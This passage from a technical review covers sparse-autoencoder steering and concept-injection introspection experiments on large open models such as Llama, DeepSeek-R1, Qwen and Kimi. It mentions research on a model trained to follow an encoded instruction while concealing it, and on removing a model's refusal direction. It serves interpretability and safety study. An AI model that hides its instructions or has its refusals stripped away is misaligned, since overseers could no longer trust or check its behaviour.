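Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result on a different task in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing the instruction, then had a smaller model guess what it was. SAE features helped, but writing the start of Llama's answer and letting Llama continue worked much better, succeeding more than 90% of the time. Across the models they tested, lists of tokens drawn from the activations were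 also more useful than descriptions of SAE features, which tend to be broader than the secret.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and what remains available

Earlier in 2024, Anthropic had trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model. The largest dictionary was roughly 500 times the size of Goodfire's. A larger dictionary can separate much finer concepts, and Goodfire's SAE is probably too small to show everything that Llama represents at layer 50. But Anthropic found some of the same problems in its own tests of steering. Sprejer and colleagues cite a study of social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet in which steering had unpredictable side effects and made the text less coherent at extreme strengths.

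Most of the evidence about the unreliable labels of Goodfire's SAE and the drawbacks of steering with it comes from outside researchers, who could test the SAE themselves. Only Anthropic could run such tests on Claude 3 Sonnet.

Some of these experiments are now harder to repeat. Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had deprecated its demonstration and its hosted interface, Ember. Ember included Auto Steer and the search that McKenzie and colleagues used to find their 26 features. The SAE's weights can be used without Ember, and Goodfire lists them for download on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring SAE features, also hosts the SAE and has supported steering with it since November 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Neuronpedia generates its own labels with a Gemini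 model, so its description of a feature may differ from the one in an earlier paper.

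## Sparse autoencoder features in DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire has also trained SAEs on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Steering worked differently in R1 in two ways that Goodfire had not seen in other models, and Goodfire suspects that reasoning training caused both. The published evidence on Kimi K2 Thinking is mostly a demonstration.

### Two SAEs for layer 37

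Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, a post from April 2025, presents two SAEs for the full 671-billion-parameter R1. Goodfire built a general reasoning dataset and trained one SAE on R1's activations on it. It trained the other on R1's activations on OpenR1-Math, a large collection of mathematical reasoning. Both use activations from layer 37 of 61, about as far through the model as layer 50 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

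The settings file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the download page, gives the size of the maths SAE. Its dictionary is four times as long as R1's residual-stream vector:

4 × 7,168 = 28,672 features

This SAE is k-sparse, meaning it keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. This replaces the penalty on the summed size of the entries. Here k is 128, close to the average of 121 active features in the Llama SAE.

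Goodfire reports that many features correspond to behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, in which the model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Few researchers can run R1, so Goodfire also released databases of the passages on which each feature is most active. Outsiders can use these to check whether a label fits the text, but not how the feature affects the output. Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for the general SAE and replaced it on 17 April, so earlier downloads may need replacing.

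Goodfire calls these the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) also uses SAEs trained on R1's activations to study how the model chooses its experts.

### What a mixture-of-experts model changes

SAEs for R1 and Llama both take residual stream vectors as input, and an SAE's size depends on the length of those vectors, not on the model's parameter count. R1 has almost ten times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B, but the encoder and decoder of its maths SAE have about 411 million weights, less than half as many as Goodfire's SAE for Llama. If R1 represents more concepts than Llama, its smaller dictionary will miss more of them.

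Each layer's router reads the residual stream, so the stream carries information about which experts will run next, although it does not show what each expert contributed. *RouterInterp* (2026) tested this on two smaller models, OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b. SAE features predicted the choice of experts much better than the current and previous tokens did. They also outperformed equally sparse probes that used single neurons or the directions of greatest variance.

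Like patching, steering can therefore change which experts run. In simplified form, a router scores expert i by multiplying the residual stream h by a weight vector rᵢ. With a feature direction v added at strength α, the score becomes

rᵢ · (h + αv) = rᵢ · h + α(rᵢ · v)

Suppose expert A's score is 2 points higher than expert B's at some token, and steering raises B's score relative to A's by 0.5 points per unit of strength α. B overtakes A once α exceeds 4. At very high strengths, the steering term dominates and the router picks nearly the same experts for every token. Steering could therefore change R1's behaviour abruptly by switching experts, which has no counterpart in Llama. Goodfire did not report which experts ran during its steering experiments.

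### Steering after the opening phrase

Goodfire usually starts steering at the first token of a model's response, but in R1 steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,".

In one example, Goodfire steered R1 with a feature for division on the prompt "What is 1024 times 2?", aiming to make it divide and answer 512 instead of 2,048. Goodfire tried steering strengths of up to 10 and marked those that succeeded. This is a more demanding test than changing a model's style, because the feature has to change the calculation.

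Goodfire also found attention sinks near the end of the opening phrase, whereas in other models it normally sees them at the very start of the response. Goodfire uses the term for tokens with activations far stronger than average, but it more commonly means tokens that receive a large share of the attention although they contribute little information. Tokens with one of these properties usually have the other, and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) explains why, using Qwen3-30B-A3B. A few huge entries dominate the token's vector, so dividing by the root mean square makes the remaining entries very small. The token's keys and values are then small too, but its keys still point in much the same direction as the queries of other tokens. Heads therefore attend to the token strongly but copy little from it. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*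 (2026), the huge entries come mainly from a handful of experts that respond strongly to sink tokens.

Goodfire hypothesizes that the opening phrase was so common in R1's training that the model treats it as part of the prompt. For the model, the response would then begin only after the phrase, where the sinks are. The active features fit this hypothesis, as they change sharply from the prompt and opening phrase to the rest of the trace, and again at the final answer.

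Part of the effect may simply be that R1 gives each word of a stock phrase a probability close to 1, so moderate steering doesn't change the wording. But this doesn't explain why steering that continues beyond the phrase would still fail. One could test Goodfire's hypothesis by writing a different opening for R1 and steering immediately, or by repeating the experiment on DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model. Goodfire reports neither test, so the cause could also be the model's size or its mixture-of-experts architecture.

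### A return to normal under strong steering

Stronger steering normally increases a feature's influence until the text becomes incoherent. For some R1 features, Goodfire observed that the model returned to its original behaviour before reaching that point.

The example steers R1 with a feature labelled "Answer Quickly", at strengths from 1 to 10, as it responds to the question "What is the meaning of life?" Weak steering has little effect, and stronger steering shortens the reasoning trace. At higher strengths, R1 goes back to thinking as it would without steering, and the text becomes incoherent only when the strength is raised further.

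Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly detects a confused state when its activations are too disturbed, then stops and corrects itself. Reasoning training might encourage this, since reasoning models often change their approach when they get stuck. If this is true of reasoning models in general, they could be harder to steer than ordinary models, for example away from dishonesty.

The steering formula alone does not predict a reversal. If v has length 1, its share of the vector that later layers receive, after they rescale it, is

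share = v · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

This share rises steadily towards 1 as α grows. The feature becomes more dominant, so the return to normal must come from how later layers respond or from the text the model has already written.

In experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes recovered from steering, so a model can do this without reasoning training. Across ten steering strengths, successful recoveries peaked at 1.0% of responses, just below the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Stronger steering led to repetitive text and fewer recoveries. This may not be the same effect as a regular return to normal, because Llama's recoveries are much rarer and count only if the model openly restarts its answer.

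McKenzie and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that R1 monitors its internal state. Off-topic text alone can make Llama correct itself, and about 95% of these corrections succeeded without steering, compared with about 50% under steering. R1 could likewise notice a problem by reading its own trace. Training might make such corrections more frequent without making them more successful. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic examples of self-correction, the model restarted more often, but the same share of restarts improved the answer.

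The generated text can help distinguish between the two explanations. If R1 starts to give a hasty answer and then goes back to reasoning at length, it may be responding to what it has written. That explanation doesn't work if the steered behaviour never appears in the text.

Strong steering may also push activations into regions they never reach in normal use. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, uses this to explain why only a narrow range of strengths was useful in the company's older steering demonstration. If a model represents the days of the week as a circle, a straight line from Monday to Friday passes through the middle, where there is no day. Balsam was not discussing R1, but a heavily shifted vector might similarly stop causing its later layers to produce a quick answer. A change in which experts are active could have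 the same result.

Goodfire states that it has not systematically investigated how often either effect occurs or what causes it. It does not report success rates or how many features or prompts it tested. The observations justify an experiment, but they do not establish that reasoning models resist steering.

### Features in models distilled from R1

Models distilled from R1 are much easier to study. They are existing Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning traces. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama version. Half of the 1 billion training tokens came from ordinary chats and half from R1's traces. With an average of 85 active features, the SAE explained 84.2% of the variance in the activations. Goodfire's post does not report explained variance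 for R1.

To find features related to reasoning, the researchers first chose ten words that are much more common in R1's traces than in worked solutions to the same problems. They describe R1's typical vocabulary with words such as "maybe", "but" and "wait". They then scored each feature i:

scoreᵢ = nearᵢ · Hᵢ^0.7 − elsewhereᵢ

Here nearᵢ is the feature's share of all feature activity within a few tokens of these words, and elsewhereᵢ is its share in the rest of the text. Hᵢ ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature is equally active around all ten words, so a feature that responds only to "wait" gets a low score. The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 represent uncertainty, exploration of alternatives or reflection on earlier steps.

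They then steered the model with ten of these features. The table shows accuracy by majority vote over four answers and, in brackets, the average length of the reasoning trace in thousands of tokens. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
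| 61104, uncertainty | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 16778, longest traces | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942, shortest traces | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that strengthening certain reasoning features lengthens the reasoning trace and improves performance. The effect on length is clear, but the gains in accuracy are less certain. The largest gain on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, was four more correct answers. The feature that produced it slightly shortened the traces, so longer thinking can't explain that gain. The researchers also chose nine of the ten features because they had done best on MATH-500, which inflates the later gains on that test.

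To test whether reasoning training creates these features, the team trained an SAE on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and then adapted it to the distilled model, to reasoning text, or to both. A feature counted as present in an SAE if one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. None of the 46 features was present in the original SAE or after adaptation to the distilled model alone, and only 4% were present after adaptation to reasoning text alone. After adaptation to both, 51% or 60% were present, depending on which change came first. This is fairly good evidence that training on R1's traces changed how the model represents reasoning text. However, the 46 features came from an SAE trained on the distilled model and reasoning text, which favours that combination, and the procedure still missed at least 40% of them.

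These experiments also bear on Goodfire's two observations, although they were not replications. Galichin and colleagues steered while the model generated its response and describe no need to wait for the opening phrase. In their example, the trace begins with "Okay, so I have this problem" with or without steering, but the steered trace is about 500 tokens longer. Waiting may therefore be unnecessary in this model, at least for features that affect the amount of reasoning. They tried strengths from 1 to 8 and found that 1 to 3 worked best. They report no return to normal at higher strengths, but they were looking for the best accuracy and not for that effect.

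*Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) steered the 1.5- and 8-billion-parameter distilled models without an SAE and found that attention to mathematical tokens increased in the next layer.

### Reasoning features or frequent words

The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also has features that are active on words typical of a reasoning trace. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has released SAEs for it trained on educational web text. In a small exploratory experiment with k-sparse SAEs on 32 school maths problems, one feature associated with such words was among the most active in 28 of the answers. Activations were unusually large on the first two special tokens of the prompt, so the analysis of reasoning features excluded the prompt. It did not test whether sinks also form after an opening phrase, as they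 do in R1.

R1 and the 8-billion-parameter model both have features related to backtracking or reflection, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model has features for related vocabulary. R1 and the 8-billion-parameter model also have features that shorten reasoning. R1 has "Answer Quickly", and feature 3942 in the 8-billion-parameter model cut the length of traces by 10% to 15%. But similar labels do not show that the models use the same mechanism. A more direct comparison is possible because a team at Fudan University trained an SAE for the 8-billion-parameter model on OpenR1-Math, the dataset Goodfire also used for R1's maths SAE. Readers can browse its features in Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B*.

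A feature may also respond to the words that accompany reasoning rather than to the reasoning itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, some of which used the 8-billion-parameter distilled model. In each, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and other text, then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features.

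For the remaining features, the researchers had a language model write text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrase reasoning so that the feature became inactive. No feature passed all the tests. Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason, based on a simplified model in which a reasoning activation is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. An SAE can represent the cue with a single feature, but it would need many small entries to represent g, and the sparsity penalty suppresses these. The paper proves that the recovered part of g shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions of g grows, and that a similar result holds for k-sparse SAEs.

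This criticism applies directly to the search by Galichin and colleagues, which starts from a list of words. Their steering results do not rule it out, because a feature that merely makes the model write "wait" more often could also lengthen its traces. The post that introduced Goodfire's backtracking features does not report a test of this kind. The criticism applies less to the division feature, because swapping an operator changes the problem the model solves.

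### Live steering of Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire trained an SAE on the 3 billion activations it had recorded from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. In Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast from February 2026, Goodfire's Mark Bissell used features from Kimi to steer it live. He asked the model to find a bug in SGLang's code and, while it worked, turned on feature 43205, which Goodfire had labelled as Gen Z slang. After a delay, both the reasoning trace and the visible output switched to slang. The model could still call tools to search the code.

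Bissell also mentioned features that make Kimi more concise or change which programming languages it uses. Judging by the number 43205, Kimi's SAE dictionary is probably at least six times as long as the residual-stream vector, compared with four times for R1's maths SAE.

The demonstration shows that steering a feature can change the reasoning of a trillion-parameter model while the model works on a task, but not how reliably. Goodfire's post does not report reconstruction loss, sparsity, the share of interpretable features or a success rate for steering. Bissell, who called the demonstration a "pretty hacky demo", did not measure whether the slang made Kimi worse at finding bugs.

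Goodfire argues that steering has an advantage over prompting because a prompt generally changes a model's output but not its reasoning trace. It has not published a comparison of the two on Kimi. On the podcast, Myra Deng, its head of product, said that steering through the company's first interface had not worked as well as prompting and fine-tuning.

The demonstration tests neither of the effects seen in R1. Bissell turned the feature on when Kimi was already well into its trace, after any opening phrase, and did not raise the strength to the point where the slang disappeared or the text broke down.

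## Whether large open models notice concepts injected into their activations

Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrected itself and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes returned to normal, but both may have been reacting only to the text they had written. A more direct test is to steer a model and ask whether it notices anything. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran this test on the company's closed Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Other researchers repeated it on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B, making it one of the few experiments run on both closed frontier models and large open ones. Two of the repeats used the same Llama model and got conflicting results.

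### The experiment on Claude

Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words. As in *Steering Awareness*, the vector for "bread" is the activation for the prompt "Tell me about bread" minus the average for other words. Lindsey recorded these activations in the residual stream at one layer, just before the answer.

In the test, Lindsey told the model that he could plant "thoughts" in its neural activity and would do so in half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. In the injection trials, he steered the model with the concept vector from just before this question until the end of the answer.

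Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness has four criteria. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The state must not influence the description through text the model has already written. The description must also come from an internal representation of the state, not just from an impulse to say a particular word. Lindsey could not test this last criterion directly, but the yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence, since an impulse to say "bread" does not by itself make a model answer "yes".

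In practice, a second Claude model scored the answers. It counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept and claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. The models often failed to report weaker injections, and much stronger ones made them ramble about the concept or write nonsense. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

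Some of Lindsey's controls test simpler explanations. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no. To check whether the model says yes only because that lets it talk about the concept, Lindsey also tried a prompt that invites it to discuss any concept if it detects nothing. The detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials. Random vectors had an effect only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength, and Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 out of 100 at that length.

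### The repeat on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 other nouns. They injected each of the 821 concepts at eight layers of Llama and 15 of Qwen, at several strengths. The rates in the table are averages over strengths and include only coherent answers.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen3-235B |
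|---|---|---|
| Trials with an injection | 26,272 | 61,575 |
| Detection, lowest and highest layer | 4.3% (L70), 31.7% (L30) | 3.6% (L80), 53.9% (L30) |
| Correct identification, lowest and highest layer | 0.7% (L80), 12.9% (L30) | 1.3% (L80), 13.9% (L70) |
| False positives | 0 of 50 | 0 of 30 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 21.3% | 74.8% |

Both models clearly answer yes more often with an injection than without one. Neither gave a false positive, but there were so few control trials that the true false-positive rate could be nearly 6% for Llama and 10% for Qwen. The Qwen detection rates are also uncertain, because Lederman and Mahowald's section on another experiment gives a range of 19.0% to 36.6% for layers L20 to L80 without priming, which does not include the 53.9% at L30.

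The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, most often "apple". When asked to name a word without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, so it may be Qwen's default word. This doesn't explain the guesses of Llama, which gives "apple" only 0.01% on the same prompt. "Apple" was also one of the two most common false reports from a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals.

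Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They argue that if the models had access to the content, wrong guesses would resemble the injected concept. Their grading weakens this argument. They told the grader, Claude 3 Haiku, to accept any related concept as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning", and to mark only clearly unrelated guesses as wrong, so the wrong guesses were bound to look unrelated.

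Their other experiments support the conclusion better. In Qwen, they stopped steering at the end of the question instead of continuing through the answer. Detection hardly changed, but at layers L50 to L90 the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also came later in Qwen's answers than wrong ones. With injection at L35, "apple" and other wrong guesses first appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after about 43. Whether the model reports a detection seems to be determined early, and continued steering then makes the right word more likely.

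In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok" in the conversation with the concept word. This raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and 9.3 in Llama, and detection by up to 11.4 and 7.8 points, respectively. The gain in identification is unsurprising, since a model names a word more easily after seeing it. There were still no false positives, so an odd word in the text is not enough to make either model report an injection.

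### Questions about another model and a cow

A model that says no to ordinary questions may still tend to say yes to questions about injected thoughts. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald showed the model a transcript of the experiment with another AI model and asked whether the other model had received an injected thought. The transcript contains no evidence either way, so any rise in "yes" answers must come from the injection into the answering model. At many layers, the answering model said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself, which casts doubt on the detection rates at those layers.

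At early layers, Qwen answered "yes" much more often to questions about itself than to questions about another model. In the first version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that the model has direct access to its internal state. They later found that prompt length explained much of the difference. When they put the question about Qwen itself into a transcript as long as the one used for the other model, detection at these layers fell to about the same level as for the other model. Shortening the question about the other model raised its rate of "yes" answers, though the rate often stayed below that for Qwen itself. They are now less confident in their original interpretation.

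In another test with the same wording, Qwen was asked an absurd question, whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without an injection, Qwen always said no. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers, and it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29%. Injection therefore causes some false claims, but they are less common than reports of injected thoughts at the same layer.

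### No successes in 400 trials

An independent researcher's informal repeat on Llama 3.1 405B found no successes in 400 injection trials and no false positives in 80 control trials. The injections were at layer 84 of 126, about two thirds of the way through, to match the best layer in Claude. The researcher tested two of Lindsey's concepts, love and text in capital letters, at five strengths with two versions of the prompt, 20 times each:

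2 × 5 × 2 × 20 = 400 trials

Further runs at layers 70, 90 and 100, and at more closely spaced strengths, also had no success. Weak injections left the text coherent but without the concept, while strong ones made the model name the concept in text that was otherwise nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability to notice injected concepts comes from Anthropic's post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, perhaps combined with the size of its models.

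Differences in scoring account for part of the conflict. The informal test required all of Lindsey's conditions at once, whereas Lederman and Mahowald report detection and identification separately. A detection without the right concept, the most common kind in their study, would fail the informal test. But their correct identifications reach 12.9% at Llama's best layer, or about 52 in 400 trials, and stricter grading would probably remove only some of these.

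The choice of layer matters more. Llama did best at L30 and worst around L70 and L80. Lederman and Mahowald do not state whether these labels are layer numbers or percentages of the model's depth. Either reading is possible, because the labels run from 20 to 90 in both models, although Llama has 126 layers and Qwen has 94. The two Llama studies may therefore number layers differently. The table shows what each reading implies.

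| | Labels are layer numbers | Labels are percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's best layer, L30 | layer 30 | about layer 38 |
| Label closest to layer 84 | L80 | L70 |
| Result at that label | 0.7% correct identification | 4.3% detection |

On either reading, the informal test used layers far beyond the best one, and its main layer was close to one of the worst. An identification rate of 0.7% would give about three successes in 400 trials. A detection rate of 4.3% would give at most 17, and fewer if the model often named the wrong concept. Both rates exclude incoherent answers, which are common in Llama at late layers and count as failures under strict scoring. A result of zero is therefore not surprising.

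Using only two concepts adds to the uncertainty, because some concepts are much easier to detect than others. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, measured detection for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B and found rates from 0% for monuments to 97% for trees. The model detected 258 of the 500 in fewer than 32% of trials. If concepts vary as much in Llama, two random ones would both come from this weaker group about 27% of the time:

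(258 / 500)² ≈ 0.27

Injection strength may also have affected the results. Lederman and Mahowald found that strengths of 7 to 10 worked in Llama, lower ones produced little detection, and 11 made nearly all answers incoherent. The informal test used strengths of 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18. Only 10 falls in the working range if the two studies use the same scale, but the scale depends on the length of the concept vectors, which may differ between them. The follow-up runs used finer steps, so they were less likely to miss a working strength, at least at the layers tested.

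The informal test also ran Llama with 8-bit weights, which might have disturbed a weak signal, but there is little evidence that it did. Prakash and colleagues also used 8-bit weights for Llama 3.1 405B, and their patching experiments gave the same results as on the 70-billion-parameter model. Running a few hundred trials at L30 with the same 8-bit weights would separate the effect of rounding from the effect of the layer.

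### A "yes" that fades in the last layers

Even when the large open models answer that no concept was injected, their middle layers often favour "yes". Lederman and Mahowald measured this with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after an earlier layer into logits as if that layer were the last. In trials where Llama or Qwen coherently answered no, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell sharply in the late layers. Answers alone may therefore understate how sensitive the models are to injections.

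Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a stricter design. They steered the model only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked about it, so the model had to rely on the keys and values stored from the earlier text. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After they added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The signal appeared around layer 48 of 64, peaked near layer 60 and dropped in the last two or three layers.

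The researchers also tested whether the model could tell which of nine concepts they had injected. In a shorter account by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, the same team reports that it could not name the concept unaided. When the model had to choose from a shuffled list, logit lens readings at layer 62 were correct almost every time for programming and in 89% of cases for death, but never for cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

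Smaller replications on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B also showed a drop in the last layers. The explanatory document raised balanced accuracy from 55% to 88.6% in Qwen2.5-72B but lowered it from 75.2% to 37.9% in Llama 3.3 70B.

Macar and colleagues offer a possible mechanism for the drop, based on Gemma 3 27B. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce what an MLP computes instead of a single activation vector. Without an injection, a group of late-layer features they call "gates" promotes the answer "no". An injected vector activates many features in the layers just after it, and these "evidence carriers" suppress the gates. The model is then less likely to answer "no" and can report an injection. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers but suppress the same gates, which would explain how a model can detect an injection without identifying the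 concept.

Interventions support the role of the gates. Gemma detected 39.5% of injections in a sample of 100 concepts, but only 10.1% when the researchers reset the gates to their activity without an injection. Copying the gates' activity from steered runs into unsteered ones made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of cases, so the gates explain only part of the behaviour. The evidence carriers are harder to isolate because there are hundreds of thousands of them, and removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly.

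Macar and colleagues also tested Qwen3-235B, which detected more injections than Gemma. They looked only at its answers to different prompts, so whether it has similar gates is unknown. The late-layer drop in the 70-, 235- and 405-billion-parameter models would fit such gates, but it could have other causes.

### Detection or mere disturbance

Adding a vector to the residual stream could make a confident "no" less certain just by disturbing the output. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) showed that this explains the yes-or-no results in Llama 3.1 8B. With a strong injection at the first layer, the logit of "YES" rose relative to "NO" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

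A control that only counts answers can miss such a shift. Without an injection, the logit of "YES" was 3.96 below that of "NO" on the detection question. Suppose that the gap on a factual question is 10. If the model chooses only between these two answers, the probability of "YES" changes as follows:

Detection question: σ(−3.96) ≈ 2% → σ(−3.96 + 3.19) ≈ 32%

Factual question: σ(−10) ≈ 0.005% → σ(−10 + 3.22) ≈ 0.1%

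Nearly the same disturbance produces many reports of injected thoughts but almost no wrong answers to the factual question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that the large Claude models did not have this problem. But Lindsey's control counted "yes" answers, so it does not rule out a similar shift in Claude's logits.

An informal test of 14 open models, including a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, also compared logits. On average, injection shifted answers to detection and factual questions by the same amount, but individual models differed widely in both directions. Injection also made confident "yes" answers less certain, which a general preference for "yes" can't explain. The injection stayed on while the models answered, so the test did not examine the design used by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

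Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B and found that injection strongly raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" on the detection question, but left it unchanged or lowered it at most layers on factual questions. If injection only pushed every answer towards uncertainty, it should have raised the ratio for both kinds of question. These models therefore differ from Llama 3.1 8B, although the answers about the cow show that the wording of the prompt also has an effect.

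Comparisons with random noise are less convincing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random vectors of the same length as a concept vector had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model's processing by very different amounts. A fair control would match the vectors by how much they disrupt processing rather than by length.

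Yes-or-no questions may also underestimate small models. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also picked the more strongly injected of two sentences with up to 83% accuracy. It could do both only when the injection was in the first few layers. A general push towards answering "yes" cannot produce these results, but a model could locate a disturbance without representing it as something happening to its own activations.

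Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this distinction in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In addition to injections and controls, they used prompts that tell the model it is obsessed with a concept, without editing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced Lindsey's result, detecting a fair number of injections with very few false positives, but it also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had been manipulated. When it could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, it performed near chance and mostly chose the injection. Qwen3-32B also failed to distinguish the two manipulations.

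Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general. They acknowledge that a system could monitor its own state without knowing what caused it, so failing this test doesn't prove that the models lack introspection. They could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models because it requires access to their activations.

Their objection is stronger for another kind of introspection study, in which a model predicts labels computed from its own activations. In one, Llama 3 70B had to predict how strongly it held a fact it had learned in training and a contradictory claim in the prompt. It was right 46% of the time for the learned fact and 54% for the claim. Linear probes given only the embeddings of two of the names involved, and none of the model's later activations, did slightly better, at 49% to 50% and 55% to 57%, so the task doesn't require access to internal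 states.

### Size, post-training and measurement

The evidence that large size produces this ability is weak. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in Lindsey's tests and did best, but among the other Claude models, success was not closely related to capability. Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes. Among open models, Qwen3-235B detected more injections at its best layer than Llama 3.1 405B, which is larger and took about eight times as much compute to train. Gemma 3 27B can distinguish injections from controls, so the ability does not require 70 billion parameters.

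Post-training has a clearer effect. In Lindsey's tests, none of the base models, which are trained only to predict text, named injected concepts more often than they raised false alarms. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one. Macar and colleagues then followed Olmo 3.1 32B through its training stages. After training on example answers, the model still raised many false alarms. The next stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. After it, the false alarms almost disappeared and the model still detected a moderate share of injections. Training only on the preferred answers did not have this effect.

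Post-training also seems to suppress some reports of injected concepts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Perhaps the model had learned to deny having thoughts when it learned to refuse requests. Training a model to detect injections can produce much higher detection rates. In *Steering Awareness*, a Qwen2.5 model of 32 billion parameters detected 95.5% of injections after such training. But this training may teach a model a new skill rather than reveal one it already had.

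The best explanation for the conflict over Llama 3.1 405B is that the two studies differed in layer, scoring and number of concepts, with layer probably the most important. Size and post-training can't explain it, because both studies used the same instruction-tuned model. Results for Qwen2.5-72B also conflict. Singh and colleagues found that it almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who measured probabilities instead of counting answers, found a balanced accuracy of 79% to 94% after adding almost any document to the prompt, even filler text.

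Differences in measurement could also explain some of the apparent gap between Claude and the open models. Claude's 20% is from its best layer and strength, under strict scoring. Llama 3.1 405B's 12.9% is also from its best layer, but it is averaged over strengths, graded leniently, and excludes incoherent answers. Averaging lowers the Llama figure, while lenient grading and excluding incoherent answers raise it. Injecting Lindsey's 50 concepts at L30 in Llama and applying his scoring to every answer would make the two figures comparable.

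## Anthropic's interpretability tools on Llama 3.3 70B

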